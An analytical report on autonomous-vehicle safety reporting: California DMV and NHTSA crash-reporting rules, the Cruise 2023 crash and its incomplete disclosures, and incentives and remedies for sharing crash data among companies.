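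An *immobilization* occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The company must record how long the car was stopped, how someone moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. It must also record whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 meters of each other.

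A *hard-braking event* has to meet all of these conditions:

- The automated system slows the car at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds.
- The car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed, or about 7 mph.
- The road has a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

Braking for half a second at barely over the limit slows the car by only about 2.5 meters per second, so the car must brake a little harder or longer than the first condition alone requires. For each event, the company reports what the system identified as the reason for braking, which can be "no recognized object," along with the distance to the object and the closing speed. The distance and closing speed together give the time to collision. For example, a car that brakes 20 meters from a pedestrian while closing at 10 meters per second would hit them in two seconds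 at that speed. Braking hard for nothing is a different fault, and the old disengagement counts could not distinguish the two.

The coordinates have four decimal places, which locates an event to within about ten meters. If several companies' cars brake hard at the same junction, the DMV can see that the junction may be the problem, much as an airline can with pooled data about an airport. The companies can see this only if the DMV shares the data. The sections that create the new reports require companies to upload spreadsheets to the DMV but don't require anyone to publish them. For privately owned cars, the rules let manufacturers omit the time, place and vehicle number of an immobilization or system failure, since these details could reveal the owner's movements.

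### Ways around the new measures

The new reports depend less on a test driver's temperament, but companies can still influence every count except perhaps the mileage. Companies also have more reason to do so than a pilot reporting to NASA, because the department that receives their data can restrict or suspend their permits.

Companies could manipulate even the hard-braking count, which looks the most objective because it comes from the car's own measurements. An engineer could eliminate these events by limiting the software's braking to 4.9 meters per second squared. In an emergency at 35 mph, the car would then need about 25 meters to stop, compared with about 15 if it braked at 8 meters per second squared. A less dangerous method would be to have the test driver take over and brake manually, since only braking by the automated system counts. Companies are probably most tempted to do this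 just before applying for a deployment permit, when they have to submit a year of these events.

Hard braking can itself cause harm. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reported that it had injured test drivers at both companies. A fall in the number of hard-braking events could therefore be an improvement if it came from software that detects hazards earlier. The DMV would have to check that crashes had not risen at the same time.

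A ranking by braking events per mile would again ignore differences in the roads each firm drives on. Suppose two firms drive 100,000 miles each, and both brake hard once per 1,000 miles on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, the only roads where these events are reported. If one firm does 80% of its driving on such roads and the other does 20%, they report 80 and 20 events. The mileage reports give each car's total but do not break it down by speed limit, so the second firm looks four times better. The DMV could fix this by asking firms to report their miles on these faster roads separately. The 35 mph threshold also excludes many city streets, where cars are most likely to meet pedestrians.

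Whether a company must report a system failure depends on the meaning of "malfunction." If a camera stops working and the driver takes over, the company must report it. If every component works but the car misjudges a cyclist's speed, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV could reasonably reject that argument, because the definition includes "degraded" performance and the list of causes includes the actions of other road users. But according to the California DMV, stakeholders proposed the measure partly to avoid reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety, and each company will make the first judgment about which were routine. A narrow reading would exclude some of the most useful near misses, those in which only the test driver prevented a crash. A driverless test car that malfunctions and parks itself safely at the curb appears in neither the failure reports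 nor the immobilization reports.

Cities care most about immobilizations. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city, citing emergency calls about stopped cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It argued that the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most of them came late at night, when few people were around to notice. The DMV knew of such stops only from news and social media, so the new reports should be an improvement.

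The replacement reports could still miss many of the stoppages that frustrate fire chiefs. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. But according to the Assembly's briefing, the cars ultimately completed their trips. A car that blocks a street for ten minutes and then drives on has not needed a person to retrieve or drive it, so it seems to fall outside the definition. The form makes this less clear by listing a command from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it, as one way to clear the lane. If the DMV does not count such cases, a company can reduce its figure by having remote staff get cars moving instead of sending someone to collect them.

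Outsiders can raise the count by immobilizing vehicles. In 2023 activists stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The form has space for a narrative, but a column for the cause would help separate sabotage from software faults. The recorded duration may soon matter too. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported that the penalties apply after 30 minutes. This gives companies a reason to clear cars quickly, but also to record stoppages as starting later than they did.

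The DMV has some ways to check companies' reports. It can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data and camera footage from before a system failure, and it can suspend a deployment permit over misleading data. Companies must file a report even for a month with no events, so they can be held accountable if that report is false. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by automated cars, which gives the DMV a record of events that the companies did not select. After a traffic stop, however, the officer leaves the notice in the car and relies on the company to forward it to the DMV within 72 hours.

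### The first months

Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Waymo initially said only that it was reviewing the rules and appreciated the chance to contribute, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted that the reports overlap with federal and other obligations, and that the California Teamsters union had promised legal action against the regulations as a whole.

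The rules also let the DMV limit where, when and in what weather a fleet operates. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Pony.ai and Cruise, or persuade a company to cut back voluntarily. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) because its robotaxis had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

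The new routine reports are poorly suited to finding that fault. A commercial robotaxi that enters a construction zone and keeps going has not crashed or become stuck. Hard-braking reports don't apply to it, and neither do system-failure reports, even though "construction" is one of the causes on their list. Its miles would appear in the quarterly total like any others. The DMV would learn what happened only from a road worker's call, a police notice or Waymo's answer to a direct question.

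## The US federal order to report automated-driving crashes

Since 2021, Standing General Order 2021-01 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated cars anywhere in the country. The order also covers *Level 2* driver assistance, which both steers and controls speed. NHTSA publishes most of the information it receives and uses the reports to look for safety defects, which can lead to recalls.

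### Who must report, and when

NHTSA issued the order under the Safety Act, the federal law on vehicle defects, which lets the agency demand reports from "any person" by general or special order. It therefore did not have to write a regulation and consult the public first. But the order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) counted 108 of them at the start, and there are now 106. They include carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and operators of automated fleets. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or falsely can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

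The duty to report begins when a company has *notice* of a crash. Notice means information from any source, including a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint, even if the company has not verified it. A crash counts only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so it still counts if driver assistance switches off three seconds before impact. A crash also counts if the car touches nothing but allegedly contributes to it, for instance by braking so suddenly that two other vehicles collide.

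| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to a hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days of notice | Within five days of notice |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days of notice | Not required |
| Only property damage | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something | Not required |

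The order does not require reports of near misses. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, but Waymo does not have to file a report under the order when a car passes a stopped bus without causing a crash.

### What the third amendment removed

NHTSA loosened the order after the Trump administration took office in 2025. Some observers had expected the administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The table compares the current version with NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) and *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). It omits an August 2021 amendment that changed only the filing website.

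| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, hospital cases and vulnerable road users | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days, with updates only for new information |
| Airbags and tow-aways | One day | Five days | Five days, but tow-aways only for automated driving |
| Less serious crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | All, monthly | Some, monthly |
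| Months without a crash | Report required | Report required | No report |
| Crashes that concern several companies | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

The amendment also narrowed the rule on crashes that "involve" a vulnerable road user, so that it covers only crashes in which one is struck. If a car swerved around a cyclist and scraped a parked van, the 2023 version required the car's maker to report the crash within a day, whether the car was using automated driving or Level 2 assistance. Now the maker can report it the following month if the car was driving itself, and need not report it at all if the car was using Level 2.

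NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give a sensible reason for ending the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to call NHTSA immediately about the most serious crashes. Ending the monthly "nothing to report" filings is harder to defend, because a company can now hide a crash by staying silent, when before it would have had to send the government a false statement.

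The new damage threshold mostly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. It probably removes fewer than it seems to, because even a small knock to a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than $1,000, as the main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), points out. Still, a comparison of crash counts before and after June 2025 will show some improvement that comes only from the change in reporting rules. A safer comparison would use an outcome that every version of the order covers, such as airbag deployments.

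### What the public can see

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. Each row names the company and gives the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and, in principle, a narrative. To protect privacy, NHTSA removes the day of the crash, the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and other personal details. Engineers can therefore read about a competitor's crashes without joining a data-sharing group or contributing any data.

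The file is much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for Level 2, according to its renewal request, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), even though millions of cars have Level 2 systems and far fewer can drive themselves. The totals reflect how safe the systems are, but also the stricter reporting thresholds for automated driving, how much each kind of car is driven and how many crashes each company learns about.

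#### No mileage

Companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage. In 2026, several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. It refused, saying that the order is an early-warning tool not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that collecting mileage would make it more burdensome. The burden argument is weak for robotaxi companies, which already have to report their mileage to California. It is stronger for Level 2 systems, because carmakers would need to know when millions of private owners had them switched on.

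Researchers who want to calculate a crash rate must get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company they are studying. Waymo funded an analysis of serious-injury crashes by its own employees, which combines the crashes it reports under the order with the mileage it publishes. Outsiders can check the crashes against the federal file, but there is no equivalent national record of mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has no such stake in Waymo's success, so its favorable study helps corroborate Waymo's findings. Researchers can't scrutinize a company in this way if it doesn't publish its mileage.

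Two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash statistics Tesla publishes for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). The federal crash data alone cannot be used to check such statistics, because it does not include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

#### Companies that know more report more

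Some cars automatically send crash data to their manufacturer within minutes, which is called *telemetry*. Others send nothing, and the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. If the first detects 95 by telemetry and the second learns of 20 from customers, the first would look almost five times as dangerous in the federal data.

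A carmaker can go weeks without learning of a fatal crash involving its own driving system. Consumer Reports (2026) cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia a month later, when the investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that data collection program to transmit crash data.

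The order discourages carmakers from improving their crash detection. Detecting more crashes means more reports to file and worse press coverage, and a carmaker has a valid excuse for not knowing about crashes that its cars are unable to report. Undetected harm from language models poses the same problem, but a carmaker could often solve it with equipment it already has.

#### Duplicate and misfiled reports

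Before June 2025, one crash could produce separate reports from the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator, as well as several updates, so counting each row as a crash would have counted some crashes three or more times. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same crash, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that it can be missing or wrong if, for example, a company enters the vehicle number incorrectly. The third amendment reduces duplicate reports, but companies with different information must still file separately. Some companies also labeled Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records.

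#### Redacted narratives

Companies can claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To redact a narrative, a company puts brackets around the sensitive words and sends NHTSA a justification. The agency then keeps those words out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the claim, even if the claim is weak.

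Tesla has used this option most conspicuously. In the files NHTSA released in 2025, Tesla's narratives were redacted, while Waymo's were mostly readable. The redactions remove the details another company would most want to know. The remaining fields might show that a car hit a pedestrian on a dry street, but not that the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a bus or that the car had begun to brake and then stopped braking. NHTSA can read the full text but cannot pass confidential passages to state regulators.

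A company might fairly claim a trade secret if its narrative explained how its software classified the pedestrian. That claim is harder to justify for where the pedestrian was walking, which any witness could have seen. NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow and says it will continue to review which redacted details it can release.

### Investigations that used the reports

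A few reports can reveal a hazard. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports under the order described crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving in use. One crash killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to give a useful crash rate for a fleet of that size, but all four happened in poor visibility, so investigators could examine how well the cameras worked in those conditions. Other carmakers that rely on cameras had reason to check the same thing in their own cars, but because of the redactions they had to wait for NHTSA's summary.

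Reports also contributed to an investigation of Waymo that preceded its May 2025 recall of about 1,200 cars whose software could fail to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA says that Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but it would be hard to tell how many would have happened anyway, because the agency also watches the news and reads complaints from owners. Older rules also already required carmakers to report some claims of death and injury.

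But those older rules are a poor substitute. According to NHTSA, they require reports only once a quarter, cover deaths only when somebody alleges a defect, and do not identify cars with automated systems. An operator that does not manufacture vehicles may not have to report at all.

NHTSA does not routinely verify the reports it receives under the order. It compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. Several commenters wanted independent verification, but NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports and add to their cost. The concern about delay is reasonable, since the order is meant to collect allegations while the evidence is fresh. But a company can still file a false report, as Cruise did in 2023.

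### The dispute over renewal

The current order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs permission from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to collect the same information from many companies. OMB last gave permission in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked OMB to "reinstate" the approval for another three years, which suggests that it had lapsed. If it did, a company fined for failing to file a report in the meantime could perhaps contest the fine, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number.

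NHTSA received fourteen comments before it made the request. The carmakers' association and Consumer Reports disagreed about most of what they both discussed.

| Issue | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Consumer Reports | NHTSA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Opposes the order in its current form | Extend it for three years | Keep it unchanged for now |
| Level 2 | End the reports | Keep the reports | Keep them |
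| Notice | So broad that companies must review every crash they hear of | So narrow that companies can avoid learning of crashes | Keep the definition |
| Narratives | Not raised | Publish them, with rare exceptions | Keep the three exceptions and review claims |
| Minor damage | Exclude it | Not raised | Keep the 2025 thresholds |
| Time before the crash | 5 seconds, as in a European rule | Not raised | Keep 30 seconds |
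| Deadline | Five business days | Not raised | Keep five calendar days |

The Alliance's best argument is that an order covering so many cars should go through the normal process for making regulations. Level 2 systems were available in about a quarter of new models in 2021 and about half in 2025, so an order that began with an unusual technology will soon cover most new cars. NHTSA partly agrees, since it plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would also make it harder for a later administration to drop.

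The Alliance also says that NHTSA underestimates the reporting burden. The agency allows two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours per company. This estimate omits the time companies spend on crashes that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older rules. If checking each one took 15 minutes, that would add 4,500 hours a year, or 23% of the agency's estimate. The omission is real, but the extra hours would be manageable for the car industry as a whole.

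The Alliance's case for ending Level 2 reports is weaker. It argues that NHTSA would still have the older reports and owners' complaints, but NHTSA created the order because those sources could not show which crashes involved automation. The Alliance also objects that the data lack context because they do not include mileage. That is true, but carmakers could supply the mileage, and the Alliance's recommended changes do not include it.

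A shorter window would exclude some crashes that began with a bad handover. If a system disengages on a bend and the driver struggles for eight seconds before hitting a barrier, the crash counts under the 30-second rule but not under a 5-second one. But the 30-second rule also counts crashes that the system probably didn't help cause, such as when a driver switches it off 25 seconds before running a red light and crashing. If companies recorded how many seconds before the crash the system was last engaged, researchers could choose their own cutoff.

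Consumer Reports proposed that a carmaker should have to identify and report crashes if it is technically able to receive data from its cars. NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source. That reply doesn't address the objection, because a broad definition of notice does not help if the company never checks the data. A duty to check would reduce drivers' privacy, since the carmaker would have to monitor cars it had sold. But the duty could be limited to a short signal sent after an airbag deploys. The Alliance says airbag deployment is already the most common reason for a report.

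### A national repository

A bill in Congress would replace the order for automated driving but not for Level 2. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository and require manufacturers to report to it any crash that meets the order's current five-day criteria. Reports would be due 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the manufacturer received notice of it, whichever was later. Manufacturers would also have to report their automated mileage every quarter, a requirement that would expire after five years.

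Mileage totals would fix the file's worst defect, at least for comparing a company's crash record over time. The bill doesn't call for miles by city or type of road, so rankings of companies would still not account for where each one drives. The repository would also lose the monthly reports of less serious crashes, and companies could still claim confidentiality for business information.

States would gain access to the crash reports, including confidential details if they agreed to protect them. In exchange, they could no longer require their own reports on the same crashes unless their rules were identical to the federal ones. California could apparently still collect its reports of hard braking and stranded cars, since those events usually involve no crash. The Alliance might find this compromise too weak, because it wants a national repository with no separate state or local reporting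 allowed.

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, though she expected an eventual bipartisan agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The full committee approved a separate vehicle-safety bill in May (ITS America, *Surface Transportation Reauthorization*), but in June wtfvote.us' tracking page, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, still listed the subcommittee vote as the latest action on the SELF DRIVE Act. The act would have required NHTSA to finish the repository's rules by September 30, 2026, so Congress would need to set a new date before passing it.

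## The Cruise crash of 2023 and the incentives to withhold data

The federal order relies on companies to describe their own crashes. In October 2023 Cruise, which then ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sent NHTSA a report that omitted the worst part of a crash, although more than 100 of its employees knew about that part. Few companies withhold that much, but most share little beyond what the law requires, for understandable reasons.

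### The crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car stopped completely and then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath it. It traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph.

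Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. The software had correctly tracked the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. But it classified the Cruise car's own collision with her as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car failed to recognize that it was already in the outermost lane.

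Other companies could have used this finding without seeing any of Cruise's code. They only needed to test whether their own cars would stay still when a person might be trapped underneath after a collision.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. That day the company briefed NHTSA, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The table draws on the DMV's order, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) and a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

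| Regulator | What Cruise said or showed on October 3 | When the regulator got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call in which the footage of the dragging failed to play, then a written report that omitted the dragging | October 3 |
| California DMV | A meeting in which, by the DMV's account, the video ended at the car's first stop | October 13 |
| CPUC | A phone call in which Cruise said the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance | October 19 |

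Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had played the complete video several times, but the DMV and the California Highway Patrol stood by their version, CalMatters (2023) reported. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its briefings, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials in three of them from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions afterward, so they never mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm reported that San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

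NHTSA received the video shortly before the written report, so its staff could have spotted the omission by comparing the two. Other companies could not compare them, because the agency publishes the reports but not the videos. Cruise left out the dragging again in its ten-day report. The law firm found that nobody had told the paralegal who filed that report to add it. By NHTSA's account, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash.

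On October 24, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, the company wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The CPUC called this misleading because Cruise had withheld the full story from the agency for 15 days.

### Explanations and penalties

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a fixation on correcting early news stories, which had wrongly said that the Cruise car caused the accident. It found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators.

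That last conclusion deserves some caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and Cruise's majority owner, General Motors (GM), and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The charge may not directly contradict the law firm's conclusion, since the firm focused on the oral briefings and the charge concerned Cruise's written report.

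| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 and a duty to send it collision reports |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years if Cruise complied |

Cruise first offered to pay the CPUC $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise eventually agreed to pay that total of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum.

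The fines total $2.1 million. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines. It stopped driving nationwide and recalled its software, and its chief executive and eleven other people left. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It did not mention the crash. The suspension can't have helped, but GM might have closed the service anyway.

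The DMV said it suspended Cruise both because the company had misrepresented safety information and because its cars were unsafe. The second reason would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging in its first briefing. Another company that expects to lose its permit if it tells the truth may therefore risk hiding what happened, especially if the additional fines for doing so are small.

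NHTSA used its settlement with Cruise to try to improve the company's later reports. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also had to report its mileage by zip code, along with software updates and known traffic violations. NHTSA evidently found mileage useful for supervising Cruise, though it has declined to collect it from every company under its general order.

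### What employees told researchers

Cruise withheld information that the law required it to disclose. Sandhaus and colleagues studied the more common decision to share no more than the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed their twelve participants by video for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialized automated driving. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes.

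The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One described the waste of many companies' cars recording the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most already blurred faces in their footage. The researchers concluded that privacy was a solvable problem, perhaps even an excuse, and identified two larger barriers.

One reason companies withhold safety data is that the data contain know-how that was expensive to develop. A fleet records huge amounts of ordinary driving, and engineers must work out how to find the few seconds that matter. One participant's team searched for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. Another company had employed 600 to 700 people to label data. A rival that received a company's finished dataset could learn what that company considers dangerous, where its software fails, and sometimes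 how its unreleased sensors work.

The other barrier is that employees regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One said "the data is the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem can be the first to market. Many interviewees thought their own company led the field in some kind of data work.

The shared scenario platforms that Sandhaus and colleagues propose should help with the first barrier but may do little about the second. Many participants said that identifying a safety problem often takes more time and money than solving it, so a company that shares even a bare description of a dangerous scene may be giving away the more expensive part of its safety work.

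The researchers also suggest using universities as intermediaries, helping companies pay to prepare the data, and writing rules that distinguish essential safety knowledge from design secrets. Several participants said they would be more willing to share with academics, who do not compete with them and can improve a company's reputation. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) describes another of the team's ideas, a virtual city in which every company's software must pass the same tests. Companies might contribute tests that their own cars already pass, to make passing harder for competitors. Such tests would be useful, but a company would have little reason to submit a scene its own car still fails.

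Twelve interviews can identify motives but are too few to establish how common they are. Even if the researchers had chosen the twelve at random and all had agreed on some point, up to 22% of the industry's employees could plausibly disagree. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, which may have favored unusually open people, and they acknowledge that the study reflects a Western viewpoint. Most participants were engineers or researchers. A company's lawyers, who would probably have to approve any data exchange, might have ranked lawsuits much higher.

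### Sharing as a game

Companies may withhold data even when all of them would benefit from sharing it. Suppose five firms each have one useful crash record. Sharing a record takes 2 units of value from its owner, including staff time and lost secrecy, and gives 1 unit to each of the other four firms. The table shows one firm's net gain, based on how many of the others share.

| Other firms that share | This firm shares | This firm withholds, open pool | This firm withholds, contributors-only pool |
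|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If all five firms share, each gains 2. But in an open pool, if one firm takes data without sharing any, it gains 4 while the other four gain 1 each. A firm gains 2 more by withholding, whatever the others do, so firms that care only about their own gain will all withhold and gain nothing.

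If only contributors can access the pool, firms can't benefit from it without sharing their own data. A firm then gains by sharing if at least three others do, so a pool that includes every firm can last. But an empty pool can also persist, because the first firm to contribute loses 2. A sensible organizer would therefore collect promises to share that take effect only once at least four firms have signed.

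#### Selective contributions

A contributors-only rule does not ensure that firms contribute anything useful. Suppose each firm also has a record of a scraped bumper, which is useless to the other firms, and sharing it reduces the firm's own payoff by 0.1. A firm that submits only this record gains 3.9 if the other four submit their useful ones. If all five submit scraped bumpers, each loses 0.1 and learns nothing.

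The pool's operator cannot easily stop a company from withholding records, because it does not know which ones are missing. Cruise's first federal report counted as a submission even though it omitted the part from which other companies had the most to learn.

Audits could help if the penalties were large enough. In this example, a firm gains 1.9 by swapping its useful record for a trivial one. If auditors caught the swap only 10% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 19, almost five times the value of everything the firm gets from the pool. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would lower that threshold to 3.8. Police reports, complaints and random checks of a company's logs could all make detection more likely.

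#### Rivals, leaders and shared reputations

Competition also raises the cost of sharing. If each rival's improvement costs the contributor 0.6 in lost business, the total cost of sharing rises from 2 to 4.4. That is more than the 4 a firm can gain from the others' data, so even a pool open only to contributors fails. Sharing would still have benefited pedestrians, who have no say in the firms' decision.

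A firm with far more experience than its rivals has less to gain from pooling. Suppose four firms are similar, but a fifth has already met most of the hazards in their records, so each record is worth only 0.4 to it. Joining would bring this leader 1.6 in benefits but cost it 2, so it would stay out. The others could persuade it to join by paying it 0.2 each. The leader would then have a net gain of 0.4, and each of the others would have a net gain of 1.8, compared with 1 in a pool without the leader.

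A crash at one company can also damage the others. Claims Journal noted that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox had come under heavy regulatory scrutiny along with Cruise. If sharing a record with four rivals spares a firm 0.6 of such damage per rival, the firm gains 2.4, which exceeds the original loss of 2 from sharing, so it would share even in an open pool. But a firm can also benefit from a competitor's crash, and Waymo has one fewer rival now that Cruise is gone.

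Nobody has measured these incentives for real robotaxi companies. Companies probably worry most about their shared reputation while the public is still deciding whether to accept the technology, and they probably worry more about helping rivals once they compete for passengers in the same cities.

### Legal costs

A shared record can become evidence in a lawsuit. In the United States, an injured person who sues can usually demand relevant documents from the company, and an old near-miss report may prove that the company knew about the hazard. Companies that receive shared records face a similar risk. If a pool warns its members about a type of trailer and one member's car later hits such a trailer, the victim's lawyers will ask why the company did not act on the warning.

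Trade-secret law protects a company's information only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the company needs confidentiality agreements before it shares. Giving information to a regulator also carries some risk, because the public can request government records. In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application and related correspondence. The disputed passages covered matters such as how the company handled disengagements and collisions. A Sacramento court sided with Waymo the next month. Some of this material may well have revealed valuable engineering, but it could also have helped outsiders judge whether the company's safety procedures were adequate.

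Antitrust law limits what competitors can tell each other. Crash descriptions are unlikely to help companies fix prices, but detailed mileage could reveal where a competitor plans to expand. American antitrust agencies offered guidance for healthcare providers that exchanged price and cost data. An exchange was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each statistic, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Robotaxi companies would have struggled to meet the 25% condition anyway, because Waymo would probably supply most of the miles.

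Privacy law mainly affects recordings. Under European law, a company needs a legal basis to share footage of identifiable people. Blurring faces reduces the problem, but someone who knows the time and place of a widely reported crash can often still identify the victim.

### Remedies

#### Mandatory sharing

Compulsory reporting is the most direct way to deal with free riders, because a firm cannot withhold its records simply by declining to join. California and NHTSA have both tried it, and have obtained public records that companies probably would not have published voluntarily. But Sandhaus and colleagues note that companies rarely share more than the rules require, and the Cruise case shows that they may share less.

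Regulators could make omissions harder by requiring video and vehicle data with every report of a serious injury. An official could then check the written account against the recording. The recording would have to continue well past the first impact, since the Cruise car stopped before it dragged the pedestrian. Regulators would also need staff to watch the videos and would have to keep most of the footage private.

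Fixed reporting rules can become outdated as the technology changes. In November 2024 the CPUC (2024) said its staff would be able to adapt the reporting requirements as the industry evolved. This could close gaps sooner, though frequent changes would make it harder to compare one year's data with the next.

#### Protection from liability

Legal protection makes sharing data less risky. Congress has already provided it for data on dangerous roads. Under a federal law known as Section 409, people who sue over a crash cannot obtain or use data that road authorities compiled for certain federal safety programs. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but interpreted it narrowly. People can still get a police report from the police, who collected it for their own purposes, even if the road authority's copy is protected.

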